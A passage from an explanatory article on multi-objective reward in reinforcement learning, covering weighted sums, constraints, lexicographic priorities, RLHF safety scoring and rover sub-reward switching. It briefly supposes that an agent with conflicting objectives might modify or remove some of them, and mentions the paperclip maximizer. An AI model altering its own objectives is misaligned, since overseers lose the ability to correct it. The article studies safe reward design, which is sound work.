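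Smith, who co-wrote the reply to Silver and colleagues, answered that he wouldn't call his agents single-objective because they combine the values when they select an action, not while they learn. On this view, what the agents are called matters less than whether they still have separate values when they act.

Inspecting objectives separately could also help an agent recognise an unfamiliar dilemma. The twelve researchers imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. The control system identifies it as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. A system that represents these separately and can estimate its own uncertainty could detect that it is uncertain which trade-off people want, then either ask someone or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, there may be no time to do either, and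 the system would have to act and report its decision for review.

More objectives don't always make an agent easier to understand. Smith and colleagues warn that the number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially, so it is not clear that people could predict a multi-objective agent's behaviour more easily. Even with a long list of values, people need to know which ones mattered to understand a decision.

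### When the reward leaves out a harm

Vamplew and colleagues see a danger in the pebble-collecting agent that Silver and colleagues offered as a hopeful example. They compare it to the *paperclip maximizer*, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that makes as many paperclips as possible and uses up everything else in the process. They think unrestricted maximization of one number is inherently dangerous, and that objectives for safety and ethics should be included alongside the main one.

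The example shows the danger of leaving a goal out, not of combining goals. If nobody measures the noise that wakes patients, a robot will ignore it whether its reward keeps deliveries, wear and collisions separate or combines them in a weighted sum. A designer who thinks of the noise can include it in either kind of reward.

The better argument is that designers make fewer mistakes with separate objectives. The twelve authors expect people to find it easier to specify several rewards than to construct one that captures everything. Vamplew and colleagues report that, in their work on agents that should avoid side effects, single-objective agents took much more time and effort to tune for safe behavior on some problems. They also propose using several independently designed rewards, so that a mistake in one is less likely to go unchecked.

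Smith and colleagues make a similar point about broad goals. An agent that maximizes human happiness might confine people in a pleasant cage, and a separate objective for autonomy would penalize that. A weighted sum of the two would penalize it too, but enough happiness could outweigh the loss of autonomy. Their own utility function makes a severe loss on one objective difficult to make up elsewhere, because it gives diminishing returns to gains and exponentially growing penalties to losses.

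"Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" recommends a cycle of review and adjustment, on the assumption that designers will not get the list of objectives right at the first attempt. The agent learns a set of policies, an overseer selects one, and people review the results and adjust the utility function or add an objective. A change to the utility function can take effect immediately, but a new objective takes longer because the agent has no stored values for it.

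### Which problem is the general one?

Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a method for special cases. They argue that a solution to the general problem, maximizing a scalar reward, will also solve the special ones, while a specialized solution usually won't generalize. Vamplew and colleagues argue that scalar reward is the special case, because a vector reward can have any number of entries n ≥ 1 and a scalar is the case n = 1. A method for vectors therefore also works on scalars, but a method for scalars works on a vector only after someone has reduced it to one number, which loses information.

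The second claim is mathematically correct, but Silver and colleagues mean a different kind of generality, in which one simple method works for any goal once someone has expressed it as a scalar. If an owner's preferences satisfy all five axioms and never change, a vector reward offers no better behaviour in principle. A vector (n > 1) becomes useful when the preferences break an axiom or the owner may revise them later.

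Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that multi-objective methods, though more general, usually need more computation than single-objective ones, and that the difference grows with the number of objectives. When they wrote, multi-objective work made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research, so its algorithms had been refined much less.

### Evidence from animals

If multi-objective rewards are important to intelligence, evolved brains ought to use them, and "Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" (Vamplew et al., 2022) argues that they do. Natural selection favours only reproductive success, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water, social contact and relief from pain. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Vamplew et al. acknowledge that part of the prefrontal cortex may represent different goods in a "common currency", but point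 out that food is worth more in that currency to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one.

On its own, this is evidence only against constant weights. A brain could still convert its goals into a common currency, a scalar reward whose weights change with hunger and thirst. To show that a brain keeps its objectives separate, an experiment has to change an animal's needs and test whether its behaviour changes before the animal has had a chance to learn.

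*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sugar and another signalled extremely salty water, which they disliked. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a condition the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately went to the salt lever, before tasting the salt again. If they had stored only that the lever was bad, they would have kept avoiding it.

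Millidge and his co-authors explain the result with the same arithmetic as the delivery robot's. The animal learns a separate value Vᵢ for each type of reward and multiplies it by its current need mᵢ:

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x)

The rat has learned that the lever predicts a lot of salt. When its body has too much salt, m for salt is negative, so the lever is unattractive. The drugs make m positive, and the lever immediately becomes attractive.

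They also consider adding the animal's bodily condition to its state and learning a single value for the combination. This state augmentation can let a scalar reward express a changed trade-off, but the agent may still have to learn the new trade-off by trial and error. A rat that has never lacked salt has no experience of the augmented states in which it lacks salt, so nothing guarantees that it will value the lever correctly.

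Planning could also explain the rats' behaviour, if they remembered that the lever leads to salt and worked out that salt was now useful. Millidge and colleagues do not rule this out. They prefer the simpler mechanism partly because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs.

Millidge and his co-authors looked for more direct evidence in dopamine neurons, brain cells that are thought to signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. If the brain kept only one overall value, these neurons should respond to how much an animal likes a reward and not to what kind it is. In recordings from a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana, 7 of 19 neurons responded differently to the two types. One fired less than usual at the picture for a large portion of banana, even though that was the monkey's second-favourite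 reward. Most of the neurons seemed to mix the signals for juice and banana rather than carry only one. The researchers call the test preliminary, and data from 19 neurons in one monkey can't support a much stronger conclusion.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found a different kind of vector. They trained mice to associate four smells with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds, and recorded from 50 dopamine neurons. Some neurons responded much less to the smells that signalled a longer wait, while others responded only slightly less, as if each had its own discount factor. Neurons' discount factors in this task correlated with their discount factors in a second task, which suggests that the discount factor is a lasting property of the cell.

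Using several discount factors lets an agent distinguish rewards that have the same value under one of them. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 2 after two steps both have a value of 0.5, but with γ = 0.9 their values are 0.9 and 1.62. An agent that stores both sets of values can work out how large a reward is and when it will come. In simulations, Masset and colleagues found that agents with several discount factors could also shift between short-sighted and far-sighted estimates as the situation required. A second team found that dopamine neurons together encode a map of possible rewards across time and size (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025).

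These results support the idea that a brain can keep predictions over different time scales separate, which an agent would need to do if wear mattered over months and collisions over seconds. Masset's mice were rewarded only with water, so the results don't show that a brain also keeps different objectives separate. The salt experiment is better evidence for that, but it concerns a need that animals have had a very long time to evolve a response to.

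None of this settles how engineers should build an agent, either. Silver and colleagues could reply that natural selection produced all these separate drives from a single criterion, so a scalar reward might lead an artificial agent to develop its own. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think it more practical to design the separate rewards than to wait for an agent to develop them.

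### Someone still has to choose

An agent with separate values needs a utility function to act on them. The delivery robot took the main corridor on its last day because its owner set the weight on wear to 0. If the owner had forgotten, the robot would have kept protecting bearings that were about to be scrapped. In the rat, the body's salt regulation supplies the new weight. Millidge and colleagues assume in their model that the animal knows its needs. For a robot, the designer has to build an equivalent mechanism or a person has to keep the weights up to date.

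Smith and colleagues list the difficulties that remain. Someone must put the objectives on comparable scales, or one will dominate the rest. With many objectives and a cautious utility function, an agent may find every option unacceptable and never act, although they suggest that this could be a good time to ask a person. An agent whose objectives conflict strongly might also have an incentive to modify or remove some of them.

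Keeping the objectives separate lets the owner choose better. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the agent learn a set of policies and let a person pick one. The hospital would compare 40 deliveries and 0.5 collisions a shift with 30 deliveries and 0.1 collisions, instead of guessing in advance what a weight of 20 on collisions will do. This works for a decision made once a month, but at every junction the robot must decide for itself, using whatever utility function it has at the time.

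## The case for limits and priorities instead of weights

A robot that keeps its objectives separate can still accept a collision in exchange for enough extra deliveries. Some people object to this however high the weight on collisions is, because they think safety should never be traded for other goals.

One alternative is a *constrained problem*, which maximizes performance while keeping expected harm below a limit d:

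maximize E[deliveries] subject to E[collisions] ≤ d

Here E means the average over many runs. The other alternative is a *lexicographic order*, in which the agent compares its options on safety first and on performance only if they are equally safe. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* illustrates this with an agent that has four steps to cross a small grid. From one square it goes left because left is safer, even though there is a high reward on the right. From another square both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

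The three rules can each choose a different policy. Suppose it is the delivery robot's last day, so wear no longer matters, and the robot can also stay parked.

| Policy | Deliveries | Collisions | Weighted sum (weights 1 and 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Gentle | 30 | 0.1 | 28 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum is highest for Fast, which has one collision every two shifts. A limit of 0.2 collisions per shift rules out Fast and leaves Gentle as the best remaining option. A strict priority on safety keeps the robot parked.

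Gentle would also score higher with a weight above 25, but only while demand stays the same. If Fast could make 60 deliveries, it would again score higher at a weight of 26, by 47 to 27.4. The limit still rules out Fast however many parcels it delivers.

### How training enforces a limit

The usual method adds a penalty for harm and adjusts its size during training. The penalty's weight, λ, is a *Lagrange multiplier*:

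L = E[deliveries] − λ(E[collisions] − d)

While λ stays fixed, this is an ordinary weighted sum with a weight of λ on collisions. The algorithm trains the policy under the current λ, measures how much harm it does, and then updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured collisions − d))

The penalty weight λ rises while harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it. The step size η controls how fast λ changes. If λ reaches 0, harm carries no penalty.

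For the robot, let d = 0.2 and η = 20, and suppose that each round of training finds the best of the three policies.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Collisions | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Fast | 0.5 | +6 |
| 2 | 26 | Gentle | 0.1 | −2 |
| 3 | 24 | Fast | 0.5 | +6 |
| 4 | 30 | Gentle | 0.1 | −2 |
| 5 | 28 | Gentle | 0.1 | −2 |
| 6 | 26 | Gentle | 0.1 | −2 |
| 7 | 24 | Fast | 0.5 | +6 |

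After round 7, λ returns to 30 and the last four rounds repeat. Fast wins one round in four, so collisions average exactly 0.2.

A robot that picked Fast at random on a quarter of its shifts would also average 0.2 collisions, and it would make 32.5 deliveries, more than Gentle alone. That mixture is the best solution to the problem as stated. But a limit on the average does not limit any single run, and on its Fast shifts this robot would have two and a half times the permitted collision rate.

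An ordinary reward with λ fixed at the right value does not ensure that the agent meets the limit. At λ = 25, Fast and Gentle both score 27.5, and so does every mixture of them. The agent has no reason to choose the mixture that meets the limit over driving fast every day. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that this problem arises whenever the best policy has to randomize. He adds that random choices can be hard to justify in applications such as driving, where people want an explanation for each decision.

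The oscillation in the table is a practical problem too, since training might stop on a Fast round. In a simple simulation, Szepesvári found that the policy settled only when it changed more slowly than the multiplier, and he notes that nearly all papers using two speeds do the opposite. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, also warns that these methods often oscillate or violate their limits.

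Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid the updates by using a fixed penalty that applies only to harm above the limit:

maximize E[performance] − λ max(0, E[harm] − d)

For the robot, any λ above 25 makes the one-in-four mixture the best policy. The designer has to choose a large enough λ, and the limit still applies only to the average.

With either method, the Lagrange multiplier λ finds a trade-off during training. Nothing adjusts λ once training ends, so it doesn't change the trade-off during a shift. If the hospital opens a new ward and the corridors fill with visitors, collisions may exceed the limit while the penalty stays the same.

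### The axioms that limits break

Bowling and colleagues object that a limit on an average can lead to incoherent preferences. In their example, an agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time. The designer wants to maximize the average of r₁ while keeping the average of r₂ at 0 or above.

| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

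Let A give RL or RR with equal probability. Its r₁ averages 0.5 and its r₂ averages 0, so it meets the limit, even though r₂ is −1 in half its runs. Let B always give LL, with an r₁ of 1 and an r₂ of −1. B breaks the limit, so the designer prefers A.

Now suppose each option is replaced with a coin flip between that option and RR. The flip between A and RR averages 0.25 for r₁ and 0.5 for r₂. The flip between B and RR averages 0.5 for r₁ and 0 for r₂. Both meet the limit and the second has the higher r₁, so the designer now prefers it. This reversal violates independence. It happens because the safe history, RR, offsets B's shortfall in r₂ when the two are averaged.

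The limit can also break sequential consistency, as with the taxi that abandons its plan when it finds a bridge closed. Suppose a coin flip gives the agent either RR or a choice between A and B. Before the flip, the best plan is to choose B if the choice arises. If it does arise, a designer who applies the limit afresh will prefer A.

The same limit violates continuity. Let B now be an even chance of LR or RR, which averages 0 on both rewards. It meets the limit, so it is worse than A but better than LR, which breaks the limit. Continuity requires some gamble between A and LR to be exactly as good as B. But any chance of LR, however small, pushes the average of r₂ below 0 and makes the gamble worse than B. With no chance of LR, the gamble is simply A, which is better than B. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option here, but RR meets the limit according to their own table, so the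 example needs a history such as LR.)

A strict priority breaks continuity but not independence. If A is less likely than B to cause harm, it remains so after the designer mixes each with the same third option in the same proportion. Limits and strict priorities each break at least one axiom, so neither generally has an equivalent scalar reward.

### Why designers may want limits anyway

A hospital may know it will accept one collision in five shifts without knowing how many delivered parcels would justify a collision. Szepesvári thinks most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives, and gives the example of a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. A regulator or an insurer may also set the limit, in which case it doesn't express the owner's preferences.

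The coin flips in the counterexample also matter less to a hospital that chooses one policy and runs it for thousands of shifts. The hospital cares about the yearly number of collisions, which a limit on the average controls. The objection is stronger when a single run can be catastrophic, because good runs don't make up for a catastrophe.

Another weakness of a limit is that it doesn't penalize harm below it. With a limit of 0.2, the robot will accept more collisions for one extra parcel until it reaches 0.2. An owner who dislikes every collision should therefore keep a weight on collisions as well as a limit. Collisions below the limit then count against deliveries, and no number of deliveries can justify going above it.

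### Limits in language-model training

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models' answers both helpful and harmless. A separate model learns to predict people's judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward. Safe RLHF introduced a constrained version in 2023, which scores helpfulness and harm separately and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep average harm below a limit.

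Later comparisons suggest that adding a limit is not enough. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a model whose answers were harmless 69% of the time on one dataset and 75% on another. Safe RLHF made the model more helpful but barely changed those figures, to 68% and 76%. Training for safety alone raised both above 99% but made the model much less helpful than it was at the start.

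Errors in the harm score may be partly to blame. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer was that this isn't realistic without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's scorer gave that answer a harm score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Such scorers learn largely from pairs of answers, and when both are harmless, training still pushes up the harm score of the slightly less safe one. A scorer that Pandit and colleagues trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels gave the same answer 0.05.

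Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows how much the multiplier depends on the scorer. He trained a small model that answers questions about images, and set limits on how often it helped with harmful requests and how often it refused legitimate ones. With a fairly accurate scorer, he tried three limits on harm:

| Limit on harm | Multiplier during training | Harmful answers on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
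| None | – | 12.2% |
| 20% | Peaked at 0.98, then fell to 0 | 12.0% |
| 10% | Rose to 2.0, then settled near 1.4 | 7.6% |
| 5% | Still rising when training ended | 6.5% |

Training ended without meeting the tightest limit. Freezing the multiplier at 1.42, where the 10% run had settled, left harm at 12.0%, so the higher multiplier earlier in that run had evidently helped reduce harm.

Han then distorted the scores without changing the ranking of the answers. When the scores were too high, both multipliers rose to their maximum of 10 and stayed there. When the scores were too low, the harm multiplier fell to 0, and harm was as common as with no limit. In both cases the scorer's error determined the outcome, and the designer's limit made no difference.

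A cheaper scorer had this fault naturally, reporting refusals in 18% of cases when the true figure was 2%. With this scorer, the limits reduced harm only from 8.9% to 7.6%, averaged over three runs. After Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled answers, harm fell to 4.8%. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar moving multiplier to train robots, on the grounds that a fixed penalty makes the result too sensitive to a hand-chosen weight.

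All these limits apply to averages, but a single answer with dangerous instructions can do serious harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter successors to Safe RLHF. One requires high confidence that the model is safe, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

### Gates and vetoes

A gate withholds the reward for good performance when an answer is unsafe. OpenAI used one in training GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain. Each answer to a safety-related prompt receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

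r = h × s

Because the scores are multiplied, a clearly unsafe answer (s = 0) gets zero reward, however helpful it is. If the scores were added, it could get as much reward as a safe but useless refusal. Multiplying them also encourages the model to offer something safe and useful when it can't answer in full.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training a model to refuse unsafe requests, keeping the architecture and the rest of the training the same. On about 9,000 prompts, the new method was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. The comparison was with refusal training, so it doesn't show whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

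The product is still a scalar reward, and it still lets more helpfulness make up for unsafe answers. Suppose a cautious policy always gives safe answers with h = 0.8, for an average reward of 0.8. A bolder policy gives answers with h = 1, but one in ten is clearly unsafe. Its average reward is 0.9, so optimizing the reward would select it over the cautious policy.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, using a veto that also penalizes unsafe behaviour. They trained a language model to talk with simulated dementia patients. The model makes several attempts at each conversation, and training favours those that score better than the rest. If a separate judge finds a serious safety violation, such as coercing a patient who becomes more upset, the attempt loses all credit for good care and receives a fixed penalty.

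Adding only the veto to an existing method reduced violations from 7.6% to 2.8% of test conversations, but care quality fell from 0.74 to 0.72 on a scale up to 1. Other changes, including feedback after each turn, raised quality to 0.82 but left violations at 6.8%. Adding the veto to those changes reduced violations to 2.1%, and quality stayed at 0.82. Using the veto during training made violations rarer but did not eliminate them, because nothing blocked the trained model from committing them.

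### Strict priority with a noisy estimate

Labelled examples can correct a scorer that is consistently too high or too low. Random error is harder to correct under a strict priority, because a chance difference between two estimates can decide the choice regardless of performance.

Suppose the main corridor and the service corridor both have a true collision risk of 1% per trip. After 1,000 trips through each, the robot has recorded 12 collisions in the main corridor and 9 in the service corridor, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A strict priority on avoiding collisions sends the robot down the service corridor, even if the main corridor allows one more delivery per shift. More data makes the estimates more accurate, but they will almost never be exactly equal.

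The designer could treat small differences as ties, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose three routes have risks of 1.0%, 1.4% and 1.8%, the riskier routes are faster, and the robot ignores risk differences below 0.5 percentage points. The robot chooses the second route over the first and the third over the second, because they are faster. But it chooses the first over the third, because their risks differ by 0.8 points.

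A fixed threshold avoids the cycle. Every route with a risk below 2% counts as safe enough, and the agent takes the fastest of them. *LexiSafe* (2026), a method for learning from recorded data, combines a limit with a priority. The agent first learns to keep its total safety penalties within a budget, and then improves its performance within that budget.

Noise still matters near the threshold, so a careful designer would allow a margin for error. For example, the robot could accept a route only if its estimated risk plus two standard errors is below 2%. A route with 15 collisions in 1,000 trips fails this test, while one with 150 in 10,000 passes, although the measured risk is 1.5% in both cases. The robot would have to avoid the less-tested route, even if it was faster, until someone had gathered more evidence.

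## The case for switching between sub-rewards

A weighted sum, a limit or a priority makes the delivery robot consider all its goals at every junction. Klinkhammer and colleagues propose that an agent instead pursue one goal at a time and change goals as its situation changes. They compare this to football, where a player has to pass, shoot, shake off defenders and score from corner kicks. A player who learned only from match results would learn little about corner kicks, because each result depends on everything else that happened in the match. It is easier to practise each skill separately and then learn when to use it.

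In this method, the designer first writes several sub-rewards and trains a separate policy on each. Then, at every step, an *arbitration* rule decides which policy the agent follows. It picks the policy whose sub-reward has the highest *local alignment* with the *global reward*, the reward for the whole task. Local alignment is the degree to which a sub-reward and the global reward rank the available actions alike in a given state.

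Suppose a team of rovers is exploring a plain with several points of interest, and the team earns a reward for a point only when two rovers are near it at once. One rover has learned two skills, driving to a point and driving to another rover. Which skill earns a reward, if either does, depends on where the other rovers are. If another rover is already waiting at the point ahead, the first rover should drive to that point. If no rover is at that point but one is waiting beside a different point, the first rover should drive to the waiting rover.

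Klinkhammer and colleagues also criticise Pareto methods, arguing that these methods don't let an agent do worse on one objective even when the mission would gain more overall. This criticism is unfair, because Fast and Gentle are both Pareto-optimal, and an agent that switches from Gentle to Fast accepts more wear and more collisions in return for more deliveries.

### Measuring agreement

Local alignment adapts *factoredness*, an older idea from research on teams. An agent's own reward is factored if any action that changes it also changes the global reward in the same direction, with everything else in the world held fixed. A sub-reward such as "drive to the nearest point" will not meet this condition everywhere, so Klinkhammer and colleagues measure how close it comes in a particular state or group of states.

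Let R_loc be the sub-reward and R_glo the global reward. For each pair of actions a and a′ in state s, calculate

[R_loc(s, a) − R_loc(s, a′)] × [R_glo(s, a) − R_glo(s, a′)]

The product is positive when both rewards are higher for the same action. The alignment score is the fraction of pairs with a positive product. For a group of states, it is the fraction among the pairs from all the states combined.

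Here is a state with three actions and two sub-rewards:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Sub-reward A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6/9 |
| Sub-reward B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4/9 |

Three actions make nine ordered pairs. Three of these pair an action with itself, which gives a product of 0. Sub-reward A ranks the actions as the global reward does, so the two agree on the other six pairs. Sub-reward B ranks action 2 above action 3, while the global reward ranks 3 above 2, so B disagrees on (2, 3) and (3, 2) and agrees on four pairs. The agent therefore follows the policy trained on A.

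With n actions, the highest possible score is 1 − 1/n, so perfect agreement scores only 6/9 here. This doesn't affect which sub-reward is chosen, because all the sub-rewards in a given state have the same maximum. A tie in either reward also counts as a failure to agree.

Only the ranking of the actions matters. Multiplying sub-reward A by 100 would leave its score at 6/9, so the designer doesn't have to put the sub-rewards on comparable scales. Smith and colleagues listed finding comparable scales as one of the difficulties for agents that combine several values.

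### From the formula to a lookup table

A real rover can move any distance in any direction, so nobody can list every pair of actions. Klinkhammer and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of actions instead, since the score approaches its true value as the sample grows.

They also do the sampling in advance. A program creates random worlds, moves the rovers, evaluates the objectives and stores a result for each rover's state. The state consists of eight numbers, which give the density of points and of other rovers in each of four directions. The program keeps these results in a *k-d tree*, a data structure that can find the closest stored state without checking every one. During a mission, each rover looks up the stored state most like its own and follows the policy recorded there.

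The printed algorithm for building this table differs from the formula. It evaluates two objectives, A and B, before and after moving the rovers, but uses only the values from after the move. If A is higher than B, it stores policy A for every rover in that world, and otherwise it stores policy B. It therefore doesn't check whether either objective rose or fell. It also doesn't compare either one with the global reward, and it stores a policy instead of an alignment score.

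Comparing the raw values also brings back the problem of scale. If the designer multiplied objective A by 100, policy A could win almost everywhere, even though the formula's scores would not change. The explanation describes a different rule, in which an entry replaces an earlier one if it brings a strictly positive change in the target objective. The experiments may have used that rule, and the printed algorithm may be a simplified version of it, but the algorithm as printed does not implement the formula.

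### The rover experiments

In the main experiments, a point earned a reward only when three rovers were within 4 units of it at the same time. Each point had a random value between 4 and 10. The global reward was

G = Σ (value of the point ÷ average distance of its three nearest rovers)

where the sum covers only the points that three rovers were observing. For example, a point worth 6 with rovers 1, 2 and 3 units away adds 3 to the total. If the third rover is 5 units away, the point adds nothing.

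Klinkhammer and colleagues describe seven sub-rewards. One pays a rover for reaching a point, whether or not it has company. The other six pay rovers for gathering in teams of two, three or four. Each team size has a "shared" version, in which a rover can belong to several teams at once, and an "exclusive" version, in which it can belong to only one. (Their list of training settings has only two shared-team rewards, which makes six sub-rewards in all.)

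Each policy learned from one sub-reward in a simple world that suited that sub-reward. The policy for reaching points learned in a world with one rover and three points, while one of the team policies learned with twelve rovers and no points. An evolutionary algorithm trained the policies over 1,000 generations. It kept a population of 40 neural networks for each rover, made altered copies, tested them in randomly chosen teams and favoured the ones that scored well.

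The researchers then tested whole teams in two worlds:

| | Smaller world | Larger world |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 18 | 30 |
| Points of interest | 6 | 10 |
| Size | 25 × 25 | 50 × 50 |
| Time steps | 30 | 45 |

Each world had exactly enough rovers to observe every point at once. The researchers compared the switching teams with five alternatives:

- Teams trained directly on the global reward.
- Teams trained on a *difference reward*, which is the global reward minus what it would have been without the rover in question. This isolates each rover's contribution, but when only two rovers have reached a point, G is 0 with or without either of them, so neither gets any credit.
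- Teams trained by *transfer learning*, which began with an easier version of the task. At first one rover was enough to observe a point, then the task required two, and finally three.
- Teams that followed a policy trained on a single sub-reward.
- Teams that moved at random.

The switching teams scored highest in both worlds. Teams trained on the difference reward or by transfer learning did only about as well as those following a single sub-reward. Scores fell in the larger world, but proportionally less for the switching teams. Klinkhammer and colleagues show the scores only in charts. They also describe a test with 10 rovers and 30 points in the larger world, but don't report the result.

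In a separate demonstration, one side of the world had many rovers and a single point, and the other had many points, only one of which had rovers beside it. On the first side, a rover should drive to the point, because following another rover could lead it away. On the second side, it should drive to the other rovers, because most of the points had no rovers beside them. The alignment scores favoured the right skill in each area.

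The experiments are good evidence that a combination of simple skills can solve a task that none of them solves alone. They are weaker evidence for the alignment score, because no team switched between the same skills at random or by a simple hand-written rule. The random teams chose their movements at random instead of choosing among the skills.

The experiments also didn't include a team trained on a weighted sum of the sub-rewards, which is the first thing many designers would try. *Learning in Complex Domains* says that agents trained on a single reward signal cannot learn the task, but its experiments didn't test this kind of single reward.

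*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019) describes a related comparison, also with rovers. Each rover received its own reward for being close to the nearest point, as well as the team reward. A learner that used only the team reward learned nothing useful, because that reward came too rarely. A learner that used a linear mixture of the two learned to navigate, but settled on sending a rover to a nearby point when the team needed it elsewhere. A third method succeeded by keeping the rewards separate, so that each rover could learn navigation from its own reward without changing the team's objective. The experiment shows that a weighted sum can teach the wrong behaviour in a task like this, although another weighting, or one that changed with the state, might have done better.

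### The global reward has to come first

Calculating the alignment score requires a global reward, so the method still depends on a single number. In the rover task that number is G, which determines, for instance, whether three rovers should crowd around a point worth 4 or stand farther from a point worth 10.

For the hospital robot, someone would have to write a global reward that covers deliveries, wear and collisions. If the weights were 1, 0.5 and 20, they would fix every trade-off, and the robot would switch to whichever policy scored best under them. Switching sub-rewards would let it change how it pursues the owner's goals, but not how much each goal matters. Even on its last day before being scrapped, it would switch to a policy that spares its bearings whenever that policy scored higher on the global reward.

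In the rover task, reaching points and forming teams both help the rovers observe points, so the global reward can determine which skill is more useful at any moment, just as the chance of winning determines whether attack or defence is more useful in Go. The task doesn't test whether switching can balance performance, longevity and safety, because no sub-reward measured longevity or safety.

Two of the same researchers later explained more clearly why they split up the reward. In *Multi-fitness learning for behavior-driven cooperation*, Tumer, Christopher and Yates (2020) argue that many real applications cannot be reduced to a single number, particularly when the number arrives after a long sequence of actions and depends on what several teammates do together. Those conditions may make the number hard to learn from, but they don't prevent it from expressing the goal. A defender of scalar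 reward could accept sub-rewards as a training aid and still judge the finished system by one number.

To calculate the score with this formula, an agent must know the global reward for every action it compares. In the example with three actions, it could therefore ignore the sub-rewards and take action 3. Switching is worthwhile only if the trained policies can do something that this immediate comparison can't, such as plan several steps ahead. For example, a few test movements may show that a rover gains by approaching a point, and a policy trained to do that can then take the rover all the way there.

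### When no action makes a difference

Sometimes the global reward is the same for every available action. If it were (0, 0, 0) in the earlier example, every product would be 0, so both sub-rewards would score 0/9. The global reward is 0 for every action whenever two rovers have reached a point and the third is 10 units away, because a small step by the third rover in any direction doesn't change the reward.

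Klinkhammer and colleagues acknowledge that the global reward has no slope across much of the rover world, and they leave those areas blank on their map of the best-aligned sub-rewards. The lookup table still gives the rover an answer there because it always returns the most similar stored state, but the formula gives no reason to think that the answer is right.

The layout of the test worlds may have reduced this problem. In the smaller world, six circles with a radius of 4 cover up to 48% of the area. All 18 rovers also start together in the middle, so a rover that reaches a point probably has others close by. In the larger world, the circles cover at most 20%, which may help explain why even the switching teams did worse there.

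Alignment would be least useful for a goal such as keeping the delivery robot working for five years. Almost no single turn in a corridor changes whether it lasts that long, so if the global reward came only at the end, every sub-reward would score 0. Sparse rewards are still difficult for rovers too. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses the rover problem as a test and calls it particularly challenging, because the team must carry out long sequences of coordinated actions and is rewarded only at the end.

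### Ignoring the size of a mistake

The alignment score weights every pair of actions equally, which can be dangerous. In an invented example, an agent has ten actions. Nine are harmless, with global rewards from 1 to 9, and the tenth is a catastrophe with a global reward of −1,000. Sub-reward C ranks the nine harmless actions correctly but ranks the catastrophe first. Sub-reward D ranks the catastrophe last but reverses the order of the harmless actions.

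| | Pairs that agree | Top-ranked action | Global reward for that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-reward C | 72/100 | The catastrophe | −1,000 |
| Sub-reward D | 18/100 | The least useful harmless action | 1 |

C gets all 72 ordered pairs of the nine harmless actions right, and gets wrong only the 18 pairs that include the catastrophe. D gets those 18 right and the other 72 wrong. The agent would therefore follow C, and a policy that chose the action C ranks highest would cause the catastrophe. Following D would only have meant earning 1 instead of 9.

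This could not have happened in the rover experiments, where the worst possible global reward was 0. It would matter for the hospital robot, because a sub-reward for fast delivery might agree with the global reward about almost every movement but disagree about one that hits a visitor.

A designer could fix the score by weighting each pair by the difference in global reward between its two actions. In the example, C's score would drop to 1.3% and D's would rise to 98.7%. However, this fix depends on the figure of −1,000, so somebody still has to decide how bad a catastrophe is compared with a lost delivery. Alternatively, the designer could combine switching with a limit by removing unacceptable actions before the agent compares sub-rewards.

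Even with a better score, the agent would still be choosing between policies that each pursue a single sub-reward. Suppose the robot can drive fast, drive at a moderate speed or stop. A performance sub-reward gives these actions 10, 8 and 0, and a safety sub-reward gives them 0, 8 and 10. The global reward is their sum, 10, 16 and 10, so the moderate speed is best overall. But the performance policy drives fast and the safety policy stops, so the robot can't drive at the moderate speed by choosing between them. Both sub-rewards have an alignment of 2/9, because each agrees with the global reward about only one pair of actions, counted in both orders.

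### Learning when to switch

Later work by the same research group replaced the alignment score with a selector that learns from the results of whole missions. In *Adaptive Multi-Fitness Learning for Robust Coordination*, Yates, Aydeniz and Tumer (2021) first train a collection of *behaviours*, each consisting of a policy and the sub-reward used to train it, and group similar ones. A neural network then learns which group to use in each situation, and a simple rule chooses a behaviour within that group, usually the one with the best record but sometimes another. A behaviour's record improves when the mission succeeds and worsens when it fails.

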